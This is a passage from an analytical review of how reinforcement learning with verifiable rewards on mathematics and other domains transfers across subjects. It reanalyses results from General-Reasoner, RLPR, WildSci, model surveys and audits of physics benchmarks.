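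The average weights each test equally, although the tests range from 30 to 5,000 questions. The published percentages are consistent with the following numbers of correct answers.

| Test | Questions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 19 | 22 |
| Gaokao 2024 | 91 | 30 | 43 |
| Minerva-MATH | 272 | 72 | 66 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 220 | 215 |
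| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,218 | 1,208 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 3,317 | 3,363 |
| All seven | 7,427 | 4,880 | 4,923 |

Across all questions, accuracy rose by about 0.6 points, from 65.7% to 66.3%, which is less than one standard error. The average gain across the seven tests was 3.7 points, but it came entirely from the three smallest, as scores on the other four fell on average. The only large gain, at about two standard errors, was on questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination. The net gain was 43 correct answers, too few to split by difficulty level and branch of mathematics, so the pattern by difficulty is weak support for the argument.

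The copies trained on one type of puzzle also differed in ways that are hard to predict from the theory. Training on nonograms raised the average by 2.3 points and training on graph connectivity raised it by 0.8. Training on zebra puzzles lowered it by 0.6, even though solving them is almost entirely elimination and consistency checks.

### Which subjects should gain

If unrelated practice improves a model's reasoning, its scores should rise more in subjects whose questions take several steps than in subjects that mainly require recall. EvoTD's results fit this prediction. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points in the four most quantitative subjects of MMLU-Pro (mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering), compared with about two points in the other ten combined. This suggests that the model became better at working through problems, but the improvement could be in reasoning, arithmetic or care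 in following a long calculation.

The results of graph training fit the prediction poorly. After the relabelling, the 7B model gained 3.2 points in the four quantitative subjects and 2.5 in the rest. History and law gained more than physics, and the score in computer science, the subject that teaches graph algorithms, hardly changed. A gain this close to even points to something all MMLU-Pro questions share, such as their format, at least as much as to multi-step reasoning.

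The 3B model's results are a more serious problem for the theory. The model improved at graph problems by 37 points, slightly more than the 7B model, and the improvement carried over to related tasks. Its accuracy at judging whether two papers in a citation network were linked rose from 62.2% to 79.0% on one collection. Yet its MMLU-Pro score fell. A possible defense of the theory is that a smaller model has less knowledge for better reasoning to work on. This is plausible for history or law, but less so for mathematics, where the model started at 59% and still lost almost three points.

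Guo and colleagues also used shortest-path problems to examine what the 3B model had learned. Before training, it often tried Dijkstra's algorithm, a textbook method that keeps a running list of distances to every node. It did worst with this method because it made mistakes while updating the list. After training, it mostly used breadth-first search, which explores the graph outwards one link at a time, and carried it out accurately. Guo and colleagues see this as a move towards strategies that suit the model's abilities. Choosing a method one can carry out reliably would be useful in any subject, but the 3B model is the one whose MMLU-Pro score fell.

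## Training on economics, chemistry and many disciplines at once

Training on small programs raised one model's chemistry score by 5.6 points. To judge how large that transfer is, we need to compare it with the gain from training on chemistry itself. If mathematics problems raise an economics score nearly as much as economics questions do, most of the gain from the economics questions has little to do with economics.

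### Checking free-form answers

Training on many disciplines is difficult because RLVR needs answers a program can check. For *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such answers outside mathematics. They started with WebInstruct, a collection of about five million items from forums and educational websites, and went back to the original pages to find answers written by people. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro picked out roughly a million questions with short, checkable answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash then tried each question eight times, and the researchers dropped those it always or never solved. They also removed mathematics below university level, because mathematics was over-represented. The resulting dataset, WebInstruct-Verified, has about 230,000 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, finance and other subjects.

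Correct answers to these questions take many forms. One question asks for the work done in pushing a box, and the key has 4.9 J. A model that answers 4.9 N·m is also right, since a joule is a newton-metre, but a simple matching rule rejects it. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a verifier, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads the question, the key and the answer, reasons briefly and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, the verifier accepted 78.7% and the matching rules only 22.2%. (This test catches only wrongful rejections. A verifier that accepted everything would score 100%.)

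The verifier made less difference in training than one would expect from these figures. After 120 steps of GRPO, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro with the verifier and 58.1% with the rules. Overly strict rules reject many correct answers but seldom reward wrong ones, which may be why the model still learned.

Other methods need no verifier. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, in which the model writes only its reasoning. The training program then inserts the reference answer, and the reward is the probability that the model assigns to this answer after that reasoning. If a line of reasoning leads the model to the right answer 30% of the time, a verifier would give a reward of 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the others, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. When only one wording of the answer is correct, both methods give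 the same average reward, and VeriFree's learning signal is less noisy.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unlikely token can ruin it. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, give the example of a three-token answer with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. The product is 0.0063, and raising the first probability to 0.05 makes it five times as large. RLPR uses the mean instead, which moves only from 0.537 to 0.550. It also subtracts what the answer would have scored without any reasoning:

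reward = mean probability with reasoning − mean probability without it

with negative values set to zero. The model therefore earns nothing for an answer that it already found probable.

Yu and colleagues asked people to grade a set of responses, then measured how often each reward ranked a correct response above a wrong one. On general questions, the matching rules scored 0.61 and Ma's verifier scored 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The RLPR reward scored higher than both. The comparison used only 50 questions from each of two datasets.

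They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from WebInstruct-Verified, leaving out the mathematics category. Its score on a sample of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions rose from 45.3% to 56.0%, and its MATH-500 score rose from 63.0% to 78.0%. Another team's model, trained from the same base on mathematics alone, reached 76.3% on MATH-500. Transfer thus also works from other disciplines to mathematics, although physics and engineering questions contain plenty of mathematics.

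### Subject scores after General-Reasoner training

Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train several base models on the full collection. They report MMLU-Pro scores by subject, and they include Alibaba's own Instruct versions of the same base models. The scores below are in per cent.

| Subject | 7B base | 7B Instruct | 7B General-Reasoner | 14B base | 14B Instruct | 14B General-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
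| Economics | 57.1 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 74.4 |
| Chemistry | 45.1 | 57.3 | 62.1 | 52.8 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| Computer science | 51.7 | 57.1 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 66.6 | 69.8 |
| Engineering | 34.5 | 43.1 | 48.1 | 36.0 | 39.7 | 54.8 |
| Law | 25.5 | 31.3 | 32.1 | 31.9 | 37.4 | 39.7 |
| Whole test | 47.7 | 57.0 | 58.9 | 53.3 | 62.7 | 66.6 |

General-Reasoner scored higher than the 7B base model by 10 points in economics, 17 in chemistry and 10 in computer science. But the Instruct model also gained the full 10 points in economics, so a base model can improve that much without this particular set of questions. The Instruct models are not a clean control, because they went through large and varied training too. In chemistry, General-Reasoner beats the Instruct model by between four and five points at both sizes, so the chemistry gain is harder to dismiss.

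### Why economics hardly moved in GRPO-VPS

In *GRPO-VPS*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on the same kind of mixed-discipline questions. Their method adds a bonus to GRPO's advantage for each stretch of reasoning that raises the model's probability of the correct answer, and a penalty for each stretch that lowers it. They compared it with plain GRPO on MMLU-Pro.

| Subject | Starting model | GRPO | Change | GRPO-VPS |
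|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 61.0 | 61.2 | +0.2 | 61.9 |
| Chemistry | 54.6 | 60.0 | +5.4 | 64.4 |
| Computer science | 53.4 | 57.2 | +3.8 | 57.9 |
| Engineering | 34.0 | 46.3 | +12.3 | 49.7 |
| Physics | 48.7 | 56.4 | +7.7 | 56.6 |
| Mathematics | 70.1 | 75.5 | +5.4 | 76.9 |
| Business | 53.7 | 57.6 | +3.9 | 58.8 |
| History | 33.0 | 31.2 | −1.8 | 32.3 |
| Law | 24.8 | 22.1 | −2.7 | 23.9 |
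| Whole test | 49.7 | 52.7 | +3.0 | 54.4 |

GRPO added 7.4 points in mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering, and 0.6 points in the other ten subjects combined, with subjects weighted by their number of questions in the full benchmark. Wang and colleagues list economics and business among the subjects in the training data, but of the two, only business improved.

The simplest explanation is chance. Wang and colleagues followed the set-up of RLPR, which tests on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. About 70 of those would be on economics, and a score on 70 questions has a standard error of almost six points. It is unclear from the published figures whether they used such a sample, but a single pass over all 410 computer science questions could not produce the reported score of 57.2%. If they did, a real economics gain of several points could easily show up as +0.2, and the loss in law could also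 be due to chance.

The starting model probably also matters. In Zhou and colleagues' VeriFree experiments, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 45.7% in economics. Reinforcement learning on general questions raised this to 55.2% with a verifier and 53.1% without one. The released Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason, scored 53.9% with its thinking mode off and 64.5% with it on. Wang and colleagues' model started at 61.0%, so they almost certainly began with the released version, whose economics score had little left to gain from learning how to answer. This cannot be the full explanation, because the same starting model still gained 5.4 points in chemistry.

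The amount of calculation may explain the difference between the two subjects, since economics questions give a model that has become better at long derivations fewer chances to use that skill. The training questions may also contribute. Ma and colleagues note that economics answers are more often multiple-choice, a format that also rewards lucky guesses.

Some of the gain in the quantitative subjects may have come from finishing more answers within the length limit. The starting model's GPQA score works out to 17.8%, well below chance, so many of its answers must have been unusable. GRPO training cut its average MMLU-Pro answer from 1,264 tokens to 862. In Zhou's tests, switching on the same model's thinking mode raised scores in 12 of 14 subjects but lowered engineering from 35.9% to 27.0%, presumably because long calculations hit the limit. If so, a model that learns to give shorter answers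 should gain most in engineering and little in economics, and the trained model's gains followed this pattern.

### Questions written from research papers

*WildSci* (Liu, Nathani and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead of free-form answers. A language model wrote the questions from open-access papers in *Nature Communications*, then rephrased them and expanded the choices to as many as ten. Several models answered each question, and the researchers sorted the questions by how well those answers agreed with the answer key. The 56,000 questions cover nine disciplines, with many on materials science and biochemistry and few on social science. The researchers searched for shared runs of 13 words and found no overlap with MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA or GPQA.

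Training with GRPO on the questions that all the models had answered correctly raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 31.5% to 42.5% on MMLU-Pro, and the 3B model from 44.2% to 49.3%. In a 1.5B run on somewhat harder questions, scores jumped in the first 100 steps, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the model learning the multiple-choice format. After that, chemistry, physics and engineering improved steadily, while law, history and philosophy fluctuated and gained more slowly.

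Formatting explains only part of the jump. By step 5 the researchers could already extract an answer from 89% of responses, and by step 20 from about 95%. The rest of the rise before step 100 must have another cause, perhaps practice at weighing many options.

Liu and colleagues attribute the later split to coverage, since the dataset has more questions in the subjects whose scores rose steadily. But those subjects also involve the most calculation, and they gained the most from EvoTD's program exercises, which contained no science. The WildSci results therefore cannot show whether coverage or calculation explains the split. The small number of history and philosophy questions also makes the results in those two subjects look more erratic.

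The final scores also show how much results in one subject can vary between similar runs. Two 1.5B models trained on different parts of WildSci scored within a point of each other on the whole test and in economics (54.0% and 53.4%), but they scored 46.6% and 40.7% in computer science. That gap is larger than many of the transfer effects reported for that subject.

### Training on economics alone

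Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, trained a model called Recon entirely on economic reasoning. They collected 2,100 problems that were hard for existing models and kept 300 of them for testing. The problems covered 15 categories, including repeated games, behavioural biases and the likely order of economic events. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They trained it first with SFT on 868 correct solutions by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and then with GRPO on the 1,800 training problems.

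On the 300 test problems, the published score rose from 48.3% to 59.7% after SFT and to 63.0% after GRPO. However, Zhou and colleagues also report 186 correct answers after GRPO, which is 62.0%. Either way, most of the gain came from SFT, which added 34 correct answers. GRPO added seven more, or ten if the percentage is right, and that increase could be due to chance. The test problems come from the same 15 categories as the training problems, so the whole gain is in-domain.

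The researchers then had the model play games that it had not trained on. It played ten of them against a copy of itself, 20 times each, and the researchers counted how often play reached a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. The share rose from 59.0% to 68.5% (from 118 to 137 of 200 plays). One of the ten games accounts for eight of the 19 additional equilibria. In a second set of games, played against GPT-4o-mini, the average win rate rose from 49% to 56% over 100 plays, a difference that could be due to chance.

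Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training gave the model a transferable tendency to look for equilibria. The evidence for this is modest, and the games are close to the training problems, which include payoff tables and other game theory. The distilled starting model's earlier training may have mattered more. Before it was trained on any of the economics problems, it already scored 24.5 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reached equilibrium in only 34.5% of the self-play games, although the two models differ in other ways too. Zhou and colleagues did not test Recon on a multi-discipline benchmark, so their results don't show whether training on economics helps with chemistry, or even with the economics section of MMLU-Pro.

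### Mixing domains and choosing their order

A developer training a model in several domains has to decide whether to mix them or train on them one at a time. Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) studied this choice in *CARE-RL*, using 8,000 prompts each for mathematics, chat and instruction following. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
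| Starting model | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| Mathematics only | 61.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| Chat only | 51.6 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Instructions only | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| All three mixed | 60.1 | 43.3 | 35.9 |
| Instructions, mathematics, chat | 60.3 | 44.9 | 35.3 |
| Instructions, chat, mathematics | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| CARE-RL | 62.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 |

Training on one domain usually lowered the others by a point or two. The fall in mathematics after chat training conflicts with *Where and What to Reward?*, in which chat prompts improved mathematics considerably. Zhang and colleagues updated only a small set of added parameters and used a different reward, and a third of their mathematics average comes from a 30-question exam, so there is reason for some caution about the small losses.

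Changing the order of training mostly raised scores in one domain and lowered them in another. Putting mathematics last instead of chat raised scores by 2.0 points in mathematics and lowered them by 2.8 in chat, and the average over all eight tests was 48.3 in both cases. Mixing all the domains together gave an average of 47.8.

CARE-RL is designed to keep later training stages from undoing earlier ones. After each stage, it finds the main directions in which the parameters moved. It splits every later update into parts along those directions and a remainder. It multiplies the parts that point the same way as the earlier change by 1.2 and those that point the opposite way by 0.2, and leaves the remainder unchanged. This scaling and a new reward model for chat together raised the overall average to 50.7, each contributing about half of the gain. The best competing method reached 49.8.

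Academic subjects seem to conflict less. When Liu and colleagues trained their 1.5B model on WildSci and a mathematics collection together, it scored 42.4% on MMLU-Pro and 58.7% on the mathematics test, close to the 42.0% and 58.9% from the separate runs. The copy trained on all six GURU domains also did well across domains. A likely reason is that chemistry and mathematics problems both call for a short correct answer, while a good chat reply is a different kind of text.

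### How much mathematics alone can match

Three of these studies trained the same starting model once on mathematics and once on many disciplines. The last column below is the gain from mathematics divided by the gain from many disciplines.

| Study and starting model | Test | Start | Mathematics only | Many disciplines | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Base | MMLU-Pro | 47.7 | 56.9 | 58.9 | 82% |
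| Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B-Base | MMLU-Pro | 53.3 | 64.8 | 66.6 | 86% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Base | SuperGPQA | 26.7 | 29.8 | 34.2 | 41% |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Base | TheoremQA | 41.4 | 50.3 | 52.2 | 82% |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 31.5 | 28.9 | 42.0 | None |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | SuperGPQA | 18.1 | 17.5 | 24.4 | None |

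The table omits Ma's 14B result on SuperGPQA because the published starting scores exactly match those of the 7B Instruct model in all 13 disciplines. One of the two rows must be a copying error.

The shares above 80% are all measured from base models. Alibaba's 7B Instruct model scored 57.0% on MMLU-Pro, the same as the base model after mathematics training. Compared with the Instruct model, training on mathematics added nothing and training on many disciplines added 1.9 points. At 14B, the corresponding gains are 2.1 and 3.9 points, so mathematics produced about half the gain of many disciplines. Liu's model had already learned to follow instructions, and mathematics training lowered both its scores. It may have lost some of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of science, since it also dropped ten points on WildSci's own ten-option test.

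The share may be lower on SuperGPQA because Ma and colleagues give its 13 disciplines equal weight in the average. Law and history therefore count as much as science, and they involve little calculation that mathematics training could improve.

Individual subjects show the same contrast. Ma and colleagues also tested SimpleRL-Zoo, a family of models that other researchers trained from the same base models using reinforcement learning on mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, the 14B version scored 73.8% in economics and 66.9% in chemistry, each within a point of General-Reasoner. In computer science it scored 66.1%, 3.7 points lower than General-Reasoner. Training on mathematics alone therefore produced about 95% of General-Reasoner's gain over the base model in economics and chemistry, and about three-quarters in computer science. The 7B version is a poor guide because its score on the mathematics section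 fell after mathematics training, which suggests a problem with the answer format.

On SuperGPQA, where economics is probably less quantitative, the 14B mathematics model scored 39.9% in economics and General-Reasoner scored 44.7%. The gap at 7B was similar, and each gap is about two standard errors. Training on mathematics seems to substitute for training on economics when the questions resemble applied mathematics, but to work less well when they depend on knowledge of the field. The advantage of training directly on economics could also come partly from familiarity with the test questions. WebInstruct-Verified comes from educational websites, some SuperGPQA questions have circulated on such sites, and Ma and colleagues describe no filtering step that removes test questions.

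## Comparisons of released models

The controlled experiments trained only a few models each, most of them small. Developers have released many reasoning models along with the models those were trained from. Anyone can run both versions on the same tests and compare their scores, which takes much less computing power than training.

A comparison of released models measures the effect of a whole training recipe on each score. It cannot isolate the cause of a gain, because the models differ in training problems, method, size and starting model all at once. For example, if a model trained on code gains more in economics than another team's model trained on mathematics, the code problems may have helped, but so may longer training or a weaker starting model.

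### Eighteen open models

Hu and colleagues made this comparison for 18 models alongside their own training experiment. They began with 466 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each had at least ten likes by 23 April 2025 and a description that mentioned reasoning or chain of thought (written intermediate steps). The researchers narrowed these to 31 that had gone through reinforcement learning, first using OpenAI's o4-mini and then by hand. They kept 12 with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, public training data and a starting model that could already follow instructions. They then added Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-3B, whose training used very little outside data, and five larger versions of the chosen models.

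Each pair took the same 16 tests as in the training experiment: four in mathematics, seven in code and five in knowledge. Hu and colleagues compared the tests inside a model's training domain with those outside it. They used the same pooled change in accuracy as before, weighted by the number of questions, and also an odds ratio:

θ = Σ N R a(1 − b) / Σ N R b(1 − a)

where a is the accuracy after training, b the accuracy before, N the number of questions and R the number of runs. A value above 1 means improvement. On a single test, a rise from 50% to 60% gives (0.6 × 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.4) = 1.5, and a rise from 90% to 95% gives 2.1. The odds ratio therefore gives more credit for gains near the ceiling.

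The table combines the published averages with medians and counts worked out from the results for each model.

| Measure | Inside the training domain | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, in points | +2.87 | −3.19 |
| Median change | +1.7 | −2.5 |
| Lowest and highest | −26.0 and +30.1 | −27.9 and +24.3 |
| Models that improved | 10 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Average odds ratio | 3.10 | 1.32 |
| Median odds ratio | 1.14 | 0.91 |

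Hu and colleagues conclude that the gains do not carry over to arbitrary new domains. But the average change of −3.19 points is a poor guide to how a typical model changed. The 18 changes outside the training domain have a standard deviation of 13 points, so their average has a standard error of about 3.1 and could easily be zero. The average odds ratio even indicates improvement, because one model has a ratio of 8.5. Eight models also got worse in the domain they were trained on, which is odd and suggests that some of the scores measure something other than ability.

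### Answers the grader could not read

Fino1-8B, a finance model built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had the largest drop in score outside its domain. Hu and colleagues use it to argue that training on one kind of knowledge does not help with others. In their full results, its score on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, fell from 32.6% to 12.8%. Their text gives 3.26% and 1.28%, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

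Even the corrected scores are weak evidence of a loss of medical knowledge. PubMedQA's answers are yes, no or maybe, so guessing would get about 33% right. The starting model did no better than that, but it almost certainly knew more, since a second copy of the same Llama model in the survey, altered to refuse fewer requests, scored 73.2%. Fino1 scored 12.8%, far below guessing. This usually means that the grading program could not find an answer in many replies, although a model that nearly always answered "maybe", the rarest correct answer, would also score very low. On MedQA, the other medical test, Fino1 improved from 26.6% to 30.4%.

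Three other models changed by more than 20 points outside their domains, and each has scores that look just as implausible. Skywork-o1, trained on mathematics and code, fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, where the only possible answers are true and false. Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-14B had the largest gain, 24.3 points. Its starting model scored below 8% on 14 of the 16 tests, including 5.0% on MBPP, which tests the writing of short Python programs. The starting model of the 3B version, from the same family, scored 67.3% on MBPP, while the 7B version's scored 0.5%. Models that size can write short programs, but the three starting models, unlike the others in the survey, had no instruction tuning, so they may often have failed to give an answer in the expected form.

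Without these four models, whose scores are doubtful, the average change is −0.5 points inside the training domain and −0.3 outside it. This shows how much the contrast between +2.87 and −3.19 depends on those models, although dropping results after seeing them is not a proper analysis.

The same problem undermines comparisons by size. Hu and colleagues find that larger versions of a model do not generalize better. But the Absolute Zero family's results depend heavily on those starting scores, and the larger finance model started from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B instead of Llama.

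### The weight of law and finance

The pooled average also depends on a few large tests. Hu and colleagues do not list the weights, but one can estimate them from the published scores and averages. Among the five knowledge tests, LegalBench has about 60% of the weight and FinBench about a quarter, while the two medical tests together have little more than 1%.

A model can improve on most tests and still have a negative pooled change. Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, trained on code, improved on six of its nine tests outside code, but its pooled change was −23.3 points because its LegalBench score fell from 61.7% to 17.5%. In this survey, performance "outside the training domain" mostly means performance on legal and financial questions, and none of the tests covers chemistry.

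Five of the models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which Hu and colleagues also used in their experiment. These five have the same size and starting model, but differ in the amount of training and its settings. The last column shows results for FinBench, the test closest to economics.

| Model | Trained on | Change inside domain | Change outside | Change on FinBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
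| DeepScaleR | Mathematics | +5.4 | +1.7 | +2.7 |
| STILL-3 | Mathematics | +4.3 | −1.3 | +2.1 |
| Open-RS3 | Mathematics | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| DeepCoder | Code | +4.6 | +4.0 | +6.0 |
| ZR1 | Mathematics and code | +2.8 | −5.5 | −25.4 |

On average, these models gained 3.3 points inside their domains and lost 0.3 outside. ZR1's loss comes entirely from FinBench, where its score fell by 25 points. It improved on the other four knowledge tests, so the fall again looks more like a problem with its answers than lost knowledge. The other four models all gained on FinBench, whereas Hu and colleagues' own mathematics training lowered the same starting model's score by 7.3 points. The evidence from finance is therefore mixed, but it favours a small positive transfer from mathematics and code.

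### Labels that leave out part of the training

The survey classifies each model by the domain of its reinforcement learning, which may be only one stage of its training. It labels Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B as trained on instruction following, and counts its 13.2-point gain in mathematics and code as outside that domain. But Nvidia had also trained the model on mathematics and code with supervised fine-tuning. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 2.9% to 56.2%, an increase that training on instruction following is very unlikely to explain.

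One of Hu and colleagues' main claims is that practice in less structured reasoning helps with mathematics, and they report an average mathematics gain of 21.4 points for models trained on knowledge-intensive material. The survey has four models labelled with chat, instruction following or finance. When their mathematics scores are weighted by the number of attempts, Nemotron gains 24.0 points and the others change by +2.0, −3.5 and −10.6, an average of only 3 points across the four. The published average must use a different grouping or weighting. Nemotron, the only model with a large gain, also had mathematics in its earlier training. The survey therefore gives this claim little support. The training experiment is better evidence, but it found a much smaller gain.

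### Training method as a predictor

Huan and colleagues surveyed more than 20 open reasoning models before they ran their controlled comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning. All the models did well in mathematics, but most failed to carry their gains over to other tasks. They then used the Transferability Index to look for what separated the models whose gains carried over from the rest.

Training method was the most consistent predictor of a model's indices. Across sizes and model families, models trained with reinforcement learning had higher indices than SFT models, both on other reasoning tests and on tests that need little reasoning, where SFT models often had a negative index. Huan and colleagues allow that size and architecture may matter too, but they found no equally consistent pattern for either.

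Training method may predict transfer without causing it, because method tends to go together with other choices. Reinforcement learning often starts from base models, as with SimpleRL, while SFT often starts from models that already follow instructions, which have less room to improve and more existing ability to lose. A survey can't separate the effect of the method from that of the starting point, but its conclusion is more credible because the controlled 14B experiment, which used the same starting model and questions for both methods, gave a similar result.

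All 18 models in Hu and colleagues' survey were trained with reinforcement learning, and 12 of them lost accuracy outside their training domains, so reinforcement learning does not guarantee transfer. The two surveys conflict less than this suggests, because Hu and colleagues' results are weighted heavily towards law and finance, and the other survey tests neither.

### Physics scores at the frontier

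The companies that make the strongest models of 2026 do not disclose which problems they train them on. These models are clearly strong at mathematics. AI systems have settled long-standing conjectures, and OpenAI has published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. If reasoning carries over, the models should also have improved in other calculation-heavy subjects.

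Until recently, models seemed to lag in physics. Sous (2026) notes in *Is Physics Dead?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, and 47% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by specialists. Sous and a team of physicists then checked whether the low scores came from the models' mistakes or from flaws in the tests.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report results for six benchmarks in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed questions from their own subfields and sorted the apparent mistakes into three kinds: model errors, where the model answered a sound question wrongly; grader errors, where the grading program rejected a correct answer; and benchmark errors, where the question or its reference solution was defective.

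Some grader errors were elementary. In one problem, a rope ties together three balls of weight P with a fourth resting on top, and the reference answer for the tension is √6P/18. The grader gave no credit for the model's answer of P/(3√6), which is the same quantity. In a typical benchmark error, a CritPt question required an energy but didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

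On four of the benchmarks, the experts examined all 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. They attributed only 12 of the failures to the model. After the corrections, its scores rose on all six benchmarks. The table shows its average accuracy in per cent and the corresponding average number of questions solved.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after | Solved before | Solved after |
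|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5 | 90.2 | 26.5 | 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0 | 94.6 | 13.0 | 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0 | 92.1 | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3 | 78.7 | 95.5 | 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0 | 87.2 | 30.5 | 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3 | 87.5 | 22.6 | 47.3 |

The last two columns show that the corrections worked in different ways. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, many more of the model's answers were marked correct once a better grader read them. On Humanity's Last Exam, slightly fewer were marked correct, and the score rose only because the experts removed 86 defective questions. They had reviewed only questions that this model failed, so any defective question it got right stayed in the test. The corrected score of 78.7% therefore probably somewhat overstates the model's accuracy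 on sound questions.

CMT-Benchmark, on the theory of solids and liquids, gives the cleanest comparison because the experts reviewed every question regardless of how the model had done and used the same grader before and after. They repaired 29 questions and removed one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by 26 points. The model scored 82.6% on 56 CritPt challenges even before the experts repaired any of them. The official solutions were not available, so the experts derived their own, and some of the difference may come from disagreement between the two sets of solutions.

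The best models score close to the maximum on well-posed physics problems with a definite answer. Among other frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 78.2% on the corrected CritPt, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no tools, scored 54.6%.

*TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) found a similar result with 50 research-level problems with unpublished solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The more recent GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the literature and run programs, solved 98% of them for an average of under $3 each. Leading models had solved about 60% in preliminary results from September, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026).

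### The remaining mistakes

Ansari and colleagues also looked at 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol still mostly failed after the corrections. The failures often had causes other than missing knowledge. One question required the sum of three symmetry factors, numbers that correct for counting equivalent diagrams more than once. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals, which gives 0.09 instead of 192.

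In other cases the model used a sound principle where it did not apply. In all four attempts at a question about an exploding projectile, it treated the fragments' landing points as if their centre of mass continued along the original path. That argument requires all the positions to be from the same moment, but the fragments may land at different times. On another question, the model overlooked every time a limiting case in which electrons cannot move between sites, so the material cannot superconduct.

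Training on mathematics might be expected to teach general habits such as keeping track of what a question asks and checking when a rule holds. A model that excels at mathematics can evidently still fail at these in physics. But the model solves most of the questions and fails on only a few, and it may well make similar mistakes in mathematics.

The gap is larger on open problems. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to the kind of agents that had succeeded on mathematical conjectures. The agents made much less progress in physics and had not fully solved any of the problems by September 2026. Raju also notes the lack of breakthroughs led by agents. Sous argues that the hardest part of physics is deciding which calculation is worth doing. If so, the gap is consistent with the limits of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can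 check the result of a calculation but not whether it was worth doing. The gap could also have a simpler explanation, such as developers having put more effort into mathematics.

### Chemistry and economics at the frontier

Chemistry tests have similar problems. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for research, which estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. If so, a model that made no mistakes would score only around 70% on those questions. A low chemistry score on that exam is therefore poor evidence that models' chemistry skills have fallen behind their mathematics skills.

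*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) builds its questions from research projects that specialists in biology, chemistry, materials and physics care about, but it doesn't cover economics. It breaks each project into smaller research scenarios and ties every question to one of them. This is closer to a chemist's work than a stand-alone question about molar masses. A model trained on mathematics might improve at the calculations within a project without getting better at choosing an experiment, and a test built this way could measure the two separately.

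When models from different companies give the same answer and it is marked wrong, the cause may be an error in the answer key rather than a shared gap in their training. An expert therefore has to check the question before the shared answer can count as evidence about training. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Yue and Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 questions from MMLU, the older test behind MMLU-Pro, to four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They then examined 69 questions on which the models' shared answer conflicted with the key. The key was wrong in 63 cases, and the shared answer was right in 61.

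These 63 questions are 1.2% of those tested, which hardly matters for a model that scores 60% but could account for almost a quarter of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 95%. The effect on MMLU-Pro would differ by subject, because more than half of its economics and computer science questions came from the original MMLU, but few of its chemistry questions did. Reviewers may have caught some of the wrong answer keys when they built the newer test. Even so, a difference of a point or two between leading models in economics or computer science could come from errors in the answer keys.

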